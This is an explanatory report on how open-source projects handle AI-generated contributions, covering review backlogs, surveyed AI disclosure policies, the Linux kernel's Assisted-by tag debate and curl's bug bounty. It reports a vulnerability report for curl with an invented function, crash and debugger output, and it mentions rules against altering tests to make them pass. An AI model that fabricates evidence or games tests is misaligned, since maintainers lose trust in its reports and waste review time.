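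Better AI would raise the share of contributions worth merging, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the total review work. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for review and each contribution takes an hour. If 30 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 a week, even if all 30 are excellent. Baltes, Cheong and Treude argue in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one.

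Reviewers' time has been compared to a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding cattle but everyone loses from overgrazing. Accurate contributions can use up that time too, as the curl project found when it received security reports that were correct but hundreds of lines long.

### A project with more requests than it can review

Lamb reports that Apache DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and that the number was still rising on 1 December. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. The project says in its contributor guide that coding agents have pushed the number of open requests far beyond its review capacity, so it limits how many an outside contributor may have open.

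These figures measure the gap between how many requests arrive and how many the maintainers can decide on, not how many are flawed. Lamb believes that most of the new requests came from short prompts, with little or no human checking. His evidence is indirect but fairly persuasive. Several accounts had sent requests to more than 20 repositories in 30 days, and some had sent over 500 requests in all.

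Computing capacity also became a bottleneck. DataFusion runs automated tests on each contribution. These used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers solved this by running the tests in contributors' own copies of the repository, which uses the contributors' computing allowance from GitHub.

They have no similar way to get more reviewing time. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, writes that new requests take up so much of his time that he often needs weeks to get back to established contributors. Larger projects, such as better planning of how a query joins tables, are moving more slowly than he would like. He admits some of the delay comes from his own habit of starting too many things at once. He used to put newcomers first, because the project needed people to write code and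 teaching them was an investment. He now plans to favour people who use the software or have contributed before.

The work can also become less rewarding. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects. The maintainers kept bringing up the loss of human contact, though the organisers had expected to hear about review time. Many had enjoyed helping contributors fix bugs and learn, and they no longer knew whether they were helping a person. The group is too small to show how common this is, but review capacity could fall if maintainers quit after losing the part of the job they enjoy.

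### Maintainers who come out ahead

De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, his terminal emulator library, involve AI in some way, and he is grateful for them. Users once reported bugs, which he might fix if he had a free evening. Now many send a detailed patch. Even when the patch needs work, he has evidence of a real problem and somewhere to start. If the contributor disappears, he can finish an important fix himself.

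Whether a maintainer saves time depends on how long the same change would have taken without the contributor. Suppose the maintainer would need three hours to write a fix from scratch. With the illustrative figures above, if rejecting a flawed request takes 20 minutes, the maintainer saves time as long as more than one request in seven is worth merging. If rejecting one takes an hour, more than one in three must be worth merging. Reviewing takes more time than it saves, however good the requests are, if the maintainer could make the change in two minutes or would never have made it.

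Neil (2026) gives an example of such a change in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. A contributor with no known connection to his project sent three AI-written pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right, but Neil closed all three without comment because he didn't want to encourage more. Like de Icaza, he now receives pull requests where he used to receive issues, but he suspects that many of the senders don't use the software and mainly want something to show employers.

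De Icaza, by contrast, takes every request as a sign that a user ran into a problem. That may be a safer assumption for a specialised library than for a well-known project, where a contribution looks good on a CV. He also pays for the AI reviewers that save him time on each request. Baltes and colleagues warn that reviewers have to verify each comment such a tool makes, so the tool adds work if verifying its comments takes longer than reviewing the change unaided. De Icaza does not say how many requests he handles, and he acknowledges that his approach would be hard to scale up in projects whose few core maintainers are already overworked.

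## What do open-source projects ask contributors to disclose?

Maintainers who can't spend more time on review can still set conditions on contributions. A growing number do this through an AI policy, meaning written rules on whether contributors may use AI, how carefully they must check its output and what they must disclose. Hora and colleagues collected their 281 policies mainly from popular GitHub repositories.

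The researchers started from the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were still active in 2026. Thirty-three had a file devoted to AI policy. Another search found 317 sets of contribution guidelines that mentioned AI, and the researchers read them and found that 228 contained rules for contributors. Thirty-four repositories had rules in the configuration files that coding agents read. Some repositories appeared in more than one of these groups, so the total was 245. The researchers then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Zig programming language. The search detected a policy in only about one in eight of the popular repositories, so the results describe projects that have written rules, not open source as a whole.

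The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points: the use of AI in code, in communication and in issues or security reports, and the rules on disclosure, accountability and human involvement. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements. This 90% agreement slightly overstates how reliable the method is, because on three of the six points most policies contain no rule, and it is easy to agree that a rule is absent.

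### Permission with conditions

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Fifteen policies forbid it for contributions of any kind. Most of the policies (67.3%) require contributors who use AI to review and test the code and be able to explain it. Only nine require less, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for the result.

Maintainers are stricter about conversation than about code. They forbid AI-written comments, discussion or review replies in 27.8% of policies, twice the share that permit them. DuckDB, a database project, accepts no AI-written comments, and its maintainers may hide any they believe a model wrote. This strictness fits with the loss of human contact that maintainers described to Wasser. Rules on issues, bug reports and security reports are much rarer. More than two thirds of policies contain none, and the rest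 are split almost evenly between permitting and forbidding AI use.

Of the policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, 4.6% state that they needn't, and 46.6% don't specify. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, gives examples of projects that don't require disclosure. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, regard AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard or a code editor, and let contributors choose whether to share how they used it. The maintainers of Goose, an AI agent, would find it odd if a contributor hadn't used an agent.

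The share of projects that require disclosure is probably a little lower than reported. Hora and Robbes listed Electron, a framework for desktop applications, among the projects that require disclosure, although its maintainers only "encourage" it. The later study may include similar cases.

### Where the disclosure goes and what it contains

Hora and colleagues counted 105 places that the policies name for disclosure:

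- the pull request description (68)
- the commit message (28)
- the issue description (6)
- a comment in the discussion (2)
- a comment in the code (1)

A reviewer sees the description first, so it is the better place for a warning. A commit message stays with the code, so maintainers can search for it years later, even if the project leaves GitHub. Some projects want both. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, requires a declaration in the description and an "Assisted-by" line in every commit that contains AI-assisted work.

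The policies disagree more about what contributors should write. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements, and one policy could contribute several:

- a description of how the contributor used AI (56)
- the name of the tool (40)
- the extent of AI use (16)
- the model version (9)
- the AI-generated code (1)

Few policies require contributors to disclose the model version, so maintainers could rarely audit contributions for one model's mistakes. Of the disclosures that projects ask for, the tool's name is probably the least useful to a reviewer, because it doesn't show which parts the model wrote or whether anyone tested them.

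A policy in one of Apache's repositories comes closer to what a reviewer needs. Contributors who had substantial help from AI fill in a short form listing the kind of work the AI did, the files or subsystems affected, the checks they ran and whether those checks passed. They don't have to name the model or its provider, which protects their privacy and their employer's security. A careless contributor could give false answers, but would have to invent specific test results that a maintainer can check.

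At the other extreme, a tag can contain almost no information. In *Bad example?*, a thread on the forum of the Fedora Linux distribution, a package maintainer recounts asking a colleague to disclose AI use. The colleague asked whether to write the exact words "Assisted-by: generic LLM chatbot", an example from Fedora's policy. The maintainer thought "generic LLM chatbot" was a placeholder for the tool's real name. The person who had added the example replied that contributors could use either the generic wording or a specific name, and that earlier debates hadn't settled which was better. A reviewer learns from the generic tag only that AI was involved. That would still be enough for Kroah-Hartman, who wanted a signal to look harder.

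### Five projects, five rules

RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, has one of the most demanding disclosure rules. Contributors must disclose all AI use, naming the tool and the extent of its help in both the pull request description and the commit messages. Hora and colleagues reproduce an example of the required format, "Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-sonnet-4-6". The maintainers reject the "Co-authored-by" line, which some coding agents add by default.

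Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to rate each pull request on a three-level scale of AI use. Under its March 2026 policy, a request counted as AI-generated if an agent had written the code, the description or the commit messages, or if the contributor couldn't explain the logic without going back to the AI's output. It counted as AI-assisted if the contributor had used AI for suggestions or routine code, reviewed and tested every line, and could explain it all. The lowest level was for work done without AI.

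These criteria mix up who wrote the code with who understands it. Someone who lets an agent write a function, then tests it line by line and can explain it, partly meets the definitions of both upper levels. At the time, choosing the wrong level could get the request closed. Kornia's maintainers have since dropped penalties over the distinction, which seems wise, since an honest person could easily have chosen wrongly.

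The Python project makes disclosure optional. Its *Guidelines for using AI tools* describe it as "appreciated, while not required", but contributors must review the AI's work in detail and be ready to explain how they used the tool. In effect, contributors disclose when a reviewer asks. The guidelines also forbid changing or bypassing an existing test to make it pass. This rule targets a known kind of flaw and applies equally to someone who cheats the tests by hand.

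The maintainers of Requests make contributors delete any AI co-author tag and don't ask for another record in its place. They say they are worried about the project's copyright status. But deleting the tag doesn't change where the code came from, and it destroys the record that someone would need to investigate a copyright complaint. The stronger argument for the rule is that a co-author is someone who can answer for the work. A proposal for the 3D graphics program Blender, *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, follows this reasoning and reserves the author and co-author lines for humans. Kubeflow, a machine-learning platform, instead accepts an AI agent's name in a "Co-authored-by" line as disclosure.

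Zig's maintainers ban AI use instead of asking contributors to disclose it. The *Code of Conduct* prohibits AI-written code and prose, paraphrases of AI output, AI spelling correction, AI translation and reports of bugs found with AI. Contributors may not even ask a chatbot for advice on a comment they then write themselves. People who don't write English can post in their own language and let readers translate.

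A total ban avoids arguments about how much AI use is too much. But much of the use it forbids leaves no trace, so maintainers depend on contributors' honesty at least as much as RustPython's do. A ban can also deprive the project of useful work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how the team behind Bun, a JavaScript runtime written in Zig, changed its own version of the Zig compiler so that it built Bun four times as fast. Because of the ban, the team had no plans to offer the change to Zig. Willison also links to a Zig core contributor's reasons for not accepting the change, so the ban may not have been the only obstacle.

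### One pull request sent to three projects

Suppose Ana uses Claude Code to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent changes 12 lines. She reads each one, runs the tests and makes sure she can explain the fix, then writes the pull request description herself. The agent has added a line to the commit message naming itself as co-author. Ana leaves the line in and doesn't mention AI anywhere else.

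The table's first row shows how this request would fare under three projects' rules. The other rows show what happens if she changes only the disclosure.

| Ana's disclosure | Python | Requests | RustPython |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's co-author line only | Complies | Breaks the rule against AI co-author tags | Breaks the rule: wrong tag, no account of the extent |
| None | Complies | Complies | Breaks the rule: no disclosure |
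| "Assisted-by" line with tool and model, and the extent of AI use in both places | Complies | Probably complies | Complies |

Deleting the co-author line fixes the problem at Requests but leaves RustPython's reviewers with no sign that AI was used. Full disclosure works at all three projects, unless the maintainers of Requests would treat an "Assisted-by" line as a co-author tag. Zig's maintainers would refuse every version.

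Ana sends the same 12 lines to every project, so if they contain a hidden flaw, every project receives it, including those whose disclosure rules she followed. Breaking a project's disclosure rule also doesn't mean she was careless with the code. She may have learned her habits at Kubeflow, where the agent's line would have been enough disclosure.

### How much AI use counts?

Many projects require disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, asks contributors to indicate when a "significant portion" of their code is AI-generated. Two honest contributors could interpret that differently, one by counting lines and the other by asking who came up with the solution. A contributor who would rather not disclose can easily decide that the AI's share was small.

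Some maintainers have tried to define what counts as significant AI use. The maintainers of BeeWare, a set of tools for writing Python apps, include anything beyond simple autocomplete. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, also exempts single-line completions. Contributors may paste in snippets of fewer than 40 lines from a chatbot if they review and disclose them, but they may not submit anything that an agent wrote.

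The game engine Godot has a more complicated test, which determines what contributors may submit as well as what they must report. In June 2026, it announced a ban on using AI for "substantial pieces of code". Contributors may still use AI for menial tasks such as code completion or find-and-replace, and must disclose any use of it in writing code. Under the definition that the project later published, quoted by Hora and colleagues, whether code is substantial depends on its length and complexity, the contributor's experience, the part of the engine it affects and the risk of merging it. The maintainers presume that a change of under 15 lines is trivial "unless otherwise shown".

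Godot's maintainers chose the number partly because they reason that so short a change generally can't be copyrighted. Even if that is legally correct, it has no bearing on whether the code works. The invented patch that lost a database record changed one line of the program and added three lines of tests, so Godot's maintainers would presume it trivial. They could decide otherwise because of the risk, but only after someone had noticed it.

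The maintainers of DebOps, a toolkit for managing Debian servers, saw this weakness and require contributors to tag a commit "Generated-By: LLM" if a model created more than 10 of the added lines, or even one line that matters to the program's logic, such as a condition or a configuration value. This rule would probably cover the invented patch, but it takes more judgement to apply than a line count because someone has to decide which lines matter.

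Rust's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the main repository of the Rust programming language, treats a change as trivial, whatever its length, if there is no other way to write it or the alternatives are nearly identical, as with a corrected typo. Contributors must disclose AI use even for trivial changes, and the policy makes no exception for autocomplete. They must also disclose AI-generated text that a person has rewritten, because it still counts as "originally created by an LLM" however much it has changed. Larger AI-written changes are allowed only as an experiment. The contributor must first find a willing reviewer, and the change must be very unlikely to break Rust's safety guarantees.

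Rust's maintainers admit that they can't enforce many of these rules. They aim to "remove plausible deniability", so that a contributor has to choose between following the policy and knowingly breaking it. This is a good reason to prefer a precise threshold to a vague one, even if nobody can check compliance. Someone who hides AI use at Docusaurus can claim they thought it was insignificant, but a Rust contributor who has read the policy can't use that excuse.

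A precise disclosure rule can still miss AI help that didn't take the form of code. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, also requires disclosure when a person wrote the code but followed an AI-generated plan or design. The group's maintainers have found that people overestimate how well they understand code when an agent took most of the initiative. If the maintainers are right, a contributor who sincerely claims to understand every line may be mistaken, and reviewers have reason to ask who chose the approach.

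### Rules that keep changing

Hora and colleagues also searched the 10,000 most popular repositories and traced the history of 92 dedicated AI policy files. Maintainers created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had revised 51% of them by the time of the study. The median length of the revised files grew from 45 lines to 50.

Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files had a message that clearly explained the change. Eight of them tightened quality controls, for instance by requiring proof that an AI-assisted change works. Seven dealt with disclosure, five with human accountability and five with making the policy easier to find. Three restricted AI use further, and two of these barred AI from issues that maintainers had labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, presumably to keep them for people who were learning. The other three extended the policy to other work, such as documentation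 and AI-written reviews.

Projects have changed their rules in different directions. Before its ban, Godot discouraged AI use and prohibited only contributions made entirely by AI, according to its *Pull request rules and guidelines*. Zig has also broadened its ban. The wording that Willison quoted in April covered pull requests and comments but lacked the present clauses on paraphrasing and brainstorming. On 1 December 2026 the makers of GameMaker, another game engine, adopted Godot's guidelines for contributions to their own code, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026). The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, instead replaced their prohibition on AI-generated requests with instructions for coding agents.

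Hora and colleagues see no general move towards restriction, because the share of policies that allow AI in code rose from 78% in the earlier study to 83.3% in the later one. This comparison is weak evidence because the later study covered twice as many repositories, included hand-picked organisations and used different categories. The earlier study grouped policies that "discourage" AI with those that forbid it, while the later one had a category only for policies that forbid it. A project such as Mastodon, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI, could therefore be counted as restricting AI in the earlier study and allowing it in the later one, even if its policy stayed the same.

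Projects copy from each other's policies, which may eventually produce some common rules. The draft *AI contribution policy* of CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates the carbon emissions of computing, credits Kornia's policy as its inspiration and repeats some of its sentences. RustPython's disclosure rule matches that of Ghostty, a terminal emulator, almost word for word. But copies don't change when the original does, so other projects may still have rules that Kornia has abandoned. For now, contributors have to read each project's policy before they submit a pull request, and check it again before the next one.

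### Ten countermeasures against slop

Many maintainers also reserve the right not to read a contribution, in which case disclosure doesn't help. Hora and colleagues found 188 mentions of measures against AI slop in the 281 policies and sorted them into ten kinds.

| Countermeasure | Mentions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the request with little or no review | 91 | Apache Flink, for signs such as padded commit messages or tests that don't exercise the change |
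| Ban or block the user | 39 | Oxc, for repeated low-quality requests |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | Bitcoin, for requests that an agent opens or drives |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy, for newcomers' requests that a model mostly wrote |
| Require approval before a request | 6 | Docusaurus, for significant changes |
| Write instructions for agents | 4 | llama.cpp, where autonomous agents must stop and remove the project from their targets |
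| Label the request | 4 | Vitest, which uses "maybe automated" and closes the request after three days unless a person responds |
| Limit the number of requests | 3 | Kilo Code, with three open at a time |
| Stop accepting requests | 3 | PocketBase, except from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | Ghostty, on a list that other projects may use |

Closing requests and banning users make up more than two thirds of the mentions. A maintainer must at least glance at a request before doing either, and a request whose flaw isn't obvious still gets a full review. Vitest's label takes less of a maintainer's time, because the submitter has to act before the maintainer does any more work. The submitter's response shows that a person is there, but not that they have checked the code.

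The counts come from written policies, so they don't show how often maintainers use each measure. Some measures also discourage disclosure. At Mypy, a type checker for Python, a newcomer who admits that a model wrote most of a pull request can expect maintainers to close it, while one who conceals this may get a review. The maintainers of Deno, a JavaScript runtime, try to avoid giving contributors a reason to conceal AI use by promising not to penalize it and rejecting pull requests when they suspect it wasn't disclosed. This protects honest contributors as long as the maintainers' suspicions are usually right.

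## How did the Linux kernel arrive at its disclosure rule?

Most projects change their AI policies without explaining why. Linux kernel developers debate theirs on public mailing lists, so anyone can trace the disclosure rule from the patch that prompted it to its revision in summer 2026.

### The patch that started the argument

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who works on the kernel's stable releases, told a conference that a language model had written an entire patch merged under his name, including its description. Corbet (2025) reported the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, published by LWN, a Linux news site. Levin had reviewed and tested the code, and he presented the patch as an example of the kind of small, well-defined task that models do well.

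Levin had posted the patch that March under the title *tracing: Use hashtable.h for event_hash*. The kernel's tracing code, which logs what the kernel is doing, looks up types of event in a hash table. The patch replaced a hand-written table with the kernel's standard one. The flaw is in the line that declares the table, which used to read:

```c
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
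```

The old line ends with `__read_mostly`, an annotation that places the table among data the kernel often reads and rarely changes. Processors copy memory in small blocks, and when one processor changes an item, the others have to fetch the whole block again. Keeping rarely changed data together avoids some of those delays. The new line declares the table with the kernel's standard `DEFINE_HASHTABLE`, which lacks the annotation, although the kernel also offers a read-mostly version. Levin did not mention the omission or the AI in the description.

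A developer named Dobriyan pointed out the flaw in the comments on the day Corbet's article appeared. The flaw probably did no harm. Another commenter noted that such a large table shares few memory blocks with other data, and that dropping the annotation might even be an improvement.

Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, learned from the article that a model had written it. He had thought it looked like the output of a script and had considered asking Levin about it. He wrote that if he had known, he would have looked harder and caught the missing annotation. Instead, he trusted Levin not to remove something like that without saying so. Levin answered that he had missed it too, even though he had written the standard hash table himself. He asked why the kernel should start tagging tool-made patches after accepting them for over a decade. Rostedt replied that people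 who send such patches say so in the description, and that he himself includes the script so others can check it. He called the annotation "a red herring" and said the real issue was transparency.

In October 2012, long before coding assistants, Levin had sent a nearly identical patch, *tracing output: use new hashtable implementation*. It dropped the same annotation, also without comment, and Rostedt approved it 37 minutes later. So Levin could make this mistake without AI. The model may have learned the change from the 2012 patch, which is in public archives, but that is a guess. Since Rostedt took both patches to be Levin's own work, his earlier approval doesn't show how he would have treated one labelled as AI-generated. His claim that a label would have made the difference is plausible, but nobody can test it.

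### Tags proposed in 2025

*On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) traces the debate that followed to this case. Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" tag for patches made with any tool, including Coccinelle, a program kernel developers have long used to make systematic edits. Levin preferred "Co-developed-by", the kernel's existing tag for a second author. A second author normally has to sign off as well, so he specified that a model must not. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by", which avoids presenting the tool as an author.

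Some developers thought it was too early to choose a tag. Levin's proposal included configuration files for coding assistants, and Vlastimil Babka feared that merging these files before there were rules for people would signal that the kernel project officially accepted AI patches. Al Viro called the tools "a force multiplier" for developers who already sent machine-made patches they didn't understand. Kees Cook thought a ban would be unenforceable. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools regardless of the rules, and wanted to encourage them to be open about it.

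They also disagreed about whether the information belonged in the permanent history. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, thought it mattered only during review. Cook at first wanted to keep it out of the tags, but came to see that a tag naming the tool would let developers find every patch made with it. Rostedt hoped to find patterns of bugs that way, and Laurent Pinchart hoped to track down copyright problems.

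About 30 leading developers met in Tokyo that December. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. Levin first drafted the text in the kernel's README. At Corbet's request, Levin (2025) moved it to a separate document in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* and left a notice in the README telling language models to read that document before contributing.

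### Torvalds and "just a tool"

The kernel's Technical Advisory Board had meanwhile drafted a second document, the guidelines for tool-generated content. Leemhuis (2025) reports in *Linux: AI Guidelines for Kernel Developers Under Discussion* that when developers discussed the draft in November 2025, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, argued that AI was just another tool and needed no special rules. He still wanted disclosure, and objected to the draft's exemption for simple tools such as find-and-replace because he wanted contributors to document those just as thoroughly. According to It's FOSS, he doubted that AI needed its own tag and thought a note in the patch description would be enough.

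In January 2026, Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, wrote that treating language models as just another tool amounted to claiming that the kernel was immune to the problems they cause. Torvalds replied that Stoakes's position was silly. He argued that there was no point in writing about AI slop because the people who send it won't label it. "The documentation is for good actors", he wrote, and he didn't want it to take a side on whether AI would ruin software engineering or revolutionise it.

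Stoakes replied that he had never expected a document to stop slop. He wanted a text he could cite when rejecting patches, and he worried that headlines about the kernel accepting AI patches would attract more of them. Torvalds was right that a disclosure rule won't expose people who ignore it, but a maintainer can still cite the rule against a contributor who broke it, as Stoakes wanted. Newcomers in particular may accept a rejection more readily if it rests on a written rule rather than the maintainer's opinion.

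The final text gave each of them most of what he wanted. Dave Hansen prepared it for the board as *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* (2026). He kept chatbots and older tools such as Coccinelle under the same rules and did not mention slop, but he added a closing passage very close to one that Stoakes had written. It requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without detailed review. Stoakes approved the final version.

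Torvalds seems not to have changed his mind since. According to Cafe Bedouin's blog post *The Tag They Had to Invent*, he told the mailing list in July 2026 that Linux was not an anti-AI project and that anyone who objected could copy the code and start their own version, or leave.

### The rule, clause by clause

*AI Coding Assistants* came out with Linux 7.0 on 12 April 2026. Suppose Ana, the invented contributor from the previous section, uses Claude to write a kernel patch and checks it with sparse, a program that analyses code for errors. Her commit message would end like this:

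```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva <ana@example.org>
```

Ana has to add the second line herself because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. Banning agents from adding the line also has a practical use. Coding agents often write commit messages, and if they added the sign-off by default, it would no longer show that a person had certified anything.

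Besides reviewing the code and taking responsibility for it, Ana must make sure it meets the kernel's licensing requirements. Licensing is harder to check because she can't see what the model was trained on. In 2025, Corbet doubted that contributors could judge the copyright status of a model's output any better than maintainers could.

After the tool and model, the first line lists any specialised analysis tools, but not basic ones such as compilers and editors. Contributions "should" include the tag, which is weaker than the rule that agents "MUST NOT" sign off. In spring 2026 Corbet added a firmer version to the kernel's main guide for contributors in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, hoping that more people would see it there. Contributors now "need to acknowledge" any advanced coding tool they use, and leaving out the tag may hurt a patch's chances of being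 accepted.

In its guidelines, the board asks contributors for details that don't fit in a tag, such as which parts a tool produced, how they tested the result and, if a few short prompts generated most of the code, what the prompts were. Maintainers may treat the patch like any other, give it extra scrutiny or a lower priority, or refuse it. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code.

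Levin's patch would have met most of these requirements. He had reviewed, tested and signed off on the code, and the flaw still got through. Only disclosure was missing, and it might have changed the outcome by prompting Rostedt to look harder.

### The revision of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026), a filesystem maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that the kernel's history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and he couldn't see what anyone gained from naming their models. A generic tag would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because most people other than core contributors ignored the rule.

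Corbet recalled that recording the model's name was meant to help developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against a model, or if a model proved prone to a particular kind of security hole. He wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter, but he thought the kernel project should either enforce the rule or abandon it.

Layton went further than Brauner and sent a patch that removed the tag requirement but kept the human's duty to review the code and take responsibility for it. Kicinski had already set up his tools to delete the tags from patches he handled, to keep advertising out of the networking code's history. His better argument against the tags was his observation that the inexperienced developers whose patches most need a warning tend to leave it out, either out of shame or to get full credit.

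Babka thought a disclosure rule could not be enforced, since a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. Such a rule penalises honest contributors. Pinchart answered that hiding AI use also has consequences, because maintainers demand more from contributors they no longer trust. Stoakes had told one suspected sender of slop the same thing, but other developers disagreed with him, which led to a long and draining argument. He wanted the project to state clearly that maintainers may demand more from contributors they distrust.

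Brauner suggested instead letting each part of the kernel set its own disclosure rules. That would suit maintainers who want different things, but contributors who work across the kernel would have to learn several rules. Mauro Carvalho Chehab saw no more reason to credit a language model than a search engine. He wanted to forbid non-trivial patches that no human had reviewed and modified, and believed that bad ones were usually easy to recognise from their ornate descriptions and useless comments. That may be true of slop, but Levin's patch had neither, and Rostedt let it through even though he suspected a script.

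Theodore Ts'o added a practical reason for dropping model names: some developers use unreleased products whose names are secret. The short tag gained support, though Layton noticed that the kernel's patch-checking script flagged the new format. On 22 July Corbet prepared Brauner's change but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He asked the advisory board to approve it and asked whether it would persuade maintainers to stop deleting tags. Ryabitsev pointed out that the shorter tag had room for something more useful than a brand, such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

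By August, the documentation in linux-next, where developers collect changes for future Linux kernel releases, gave the format as "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by analysis tools. This newest wording doesn't include Ryabitsev's list of uses. Developers can still drop a change from linux-next before a release, and the format in the 7.0 documentation still includes the model version, so a contributor could reasonably follow either format.

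### What the tag can do after someone finds a flaw

Few commits carry the tag, though the number has grown quickly. The first two counts below come from Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026), and the third comes from his July reply to Brauner.

| Set of commits | Tagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, released in April 2026 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| Waiting in linux-next in April 2026 | 105 of more than 12,000 | under 1% |
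| First test version of Linux 7.2 | 706 | about 5% |

Corbet says many contributors omit the tag when they should include it, and Kicinski's deletions lower the count further. The rise could mean that more people use AI, that more of them disclose it, or both.

With the original tag, developers could search the history for a model's name and recheck its patches. The short tag would only let them find every tagged AI patch, and there are 706 of those in the first test version of 7.2 alone. A tag helps more when a problem leaves no recognisable trace in the code. If a court ruled against one company's model over copyright, for example, the short tag would leave developers with far too many patches to check. If a model often dropped annotations such as `__read_mostly`, they would do better to search for deleted lines that contain the annotation, which would also find untagged patches and human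 mistakes.

Measuring error rates is even harder, because the missing tags aren't missing at random. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 patches involve AI. Careful contributors send half of those 1,000, make mistakes in 2% of their patches and tag 80% of them. Careless contributors send the other half, make mistakes in 10% and tag 20%. Of the patches written without AI, 3% contain mistakes.

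| Group | Patches | Flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI patches | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| All patches without AI | 9,000 | 270 | 3.0% |
| Tagged patches | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Untagged patches | 9,500 | 312 | 3.3% |

The AI patches are twice as likely to be flawed, but a researcher who compared tagged with untagged patches would find almost no difference. Collecting more data wouldn't help if contributors kept omitting the tag in the same way.

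Kicinski would rather have contributors explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had triggered it and how it affects users. The August document moves in that direction with a procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. An assistant must try to build a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial, test its fix and say plainly what it couldn't test. It must leave it to a person to send the fix. A contributor can ignore this procedure as easily as the tag, but a maintainer can run the reproducer and will notice at once if it's missing.

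## How have bug bounty programs handled AI-generated reports?

In May 2025 the curl project received a vulnerability report with a reproducer, which is meant to trigger the reported fault, along with a debugger session and an analysis of the crash. All three were fabricated. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment. He blogs about how his team handles vulnerability reports, and the team publishes even the invalid ones after closing them. This makes it unusually easy to follow how the reports curl receives have changed, from the first fabrications to the large number of mostly accurate reports it gets now.

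### A crash that never happened

A submitter called evilginx (2025) sent *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to curl through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organisations. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and it carries many streams of data over one connection. According to evilginx, a malicious server could make two streams depend on each other, which would corrupt curl's memory and might let the server run its own code on the user's machine. The report told the curl team how to see this for themselves:

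1. Download aioquic, a Python library for HTTP/3, and apply a patch that lets a server send the circular dependency.
2. Start the server and connect to it with curl 8.13.0.
3. Run curl inside the debugger gdb and set it to stop at the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.
4. Watch curl crash in that function, with the value `0x4141414141414141` in one of the processor's registers.

The value in the last step makes the report more convincing. In the standard character code, 41 stands for the letter A, and the server in the report sends long runs of that letter. A register full of 41s would suggest that this data had overwritten memory it should never have reached, and security researchers look for this pattern.

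The function doesn't exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg says the debugger session, the crash and the contents of the register were also invented. Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting "AI slop" vulnerabilities*, reports that the patch wouldn't apply to current versions of aioquic, so the curl developers asked for a new one. The submitter never sent it, but explained without being asked what a cyclic dependency is, and gave basic instructions for using git. The team closed the report as not applicable.

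Some of the evidence was there from the start. Searching the source code for the function's name would have taken seconds. The debugger output appears under the heading "Expected Output", though it was supposed to record a crash that had already happened. The patch identifies the old version of the file it changes as `1a2b3c4`, which looks like a placeholder. But a reader who presumes good faith doesn't check whether the function in a crash report exists, because someone who had seen a crash would have no reason to invent where it happened. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg later told an audience he had been inexperienced and had wasted far too much time on the report.

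### From one report in six to one in twenty

curl had run its bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. Awards ranged from $500 for a low-severity vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one, and the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. By Stenberg's estimate, which Brockmeier reports, about one submission in six used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30.

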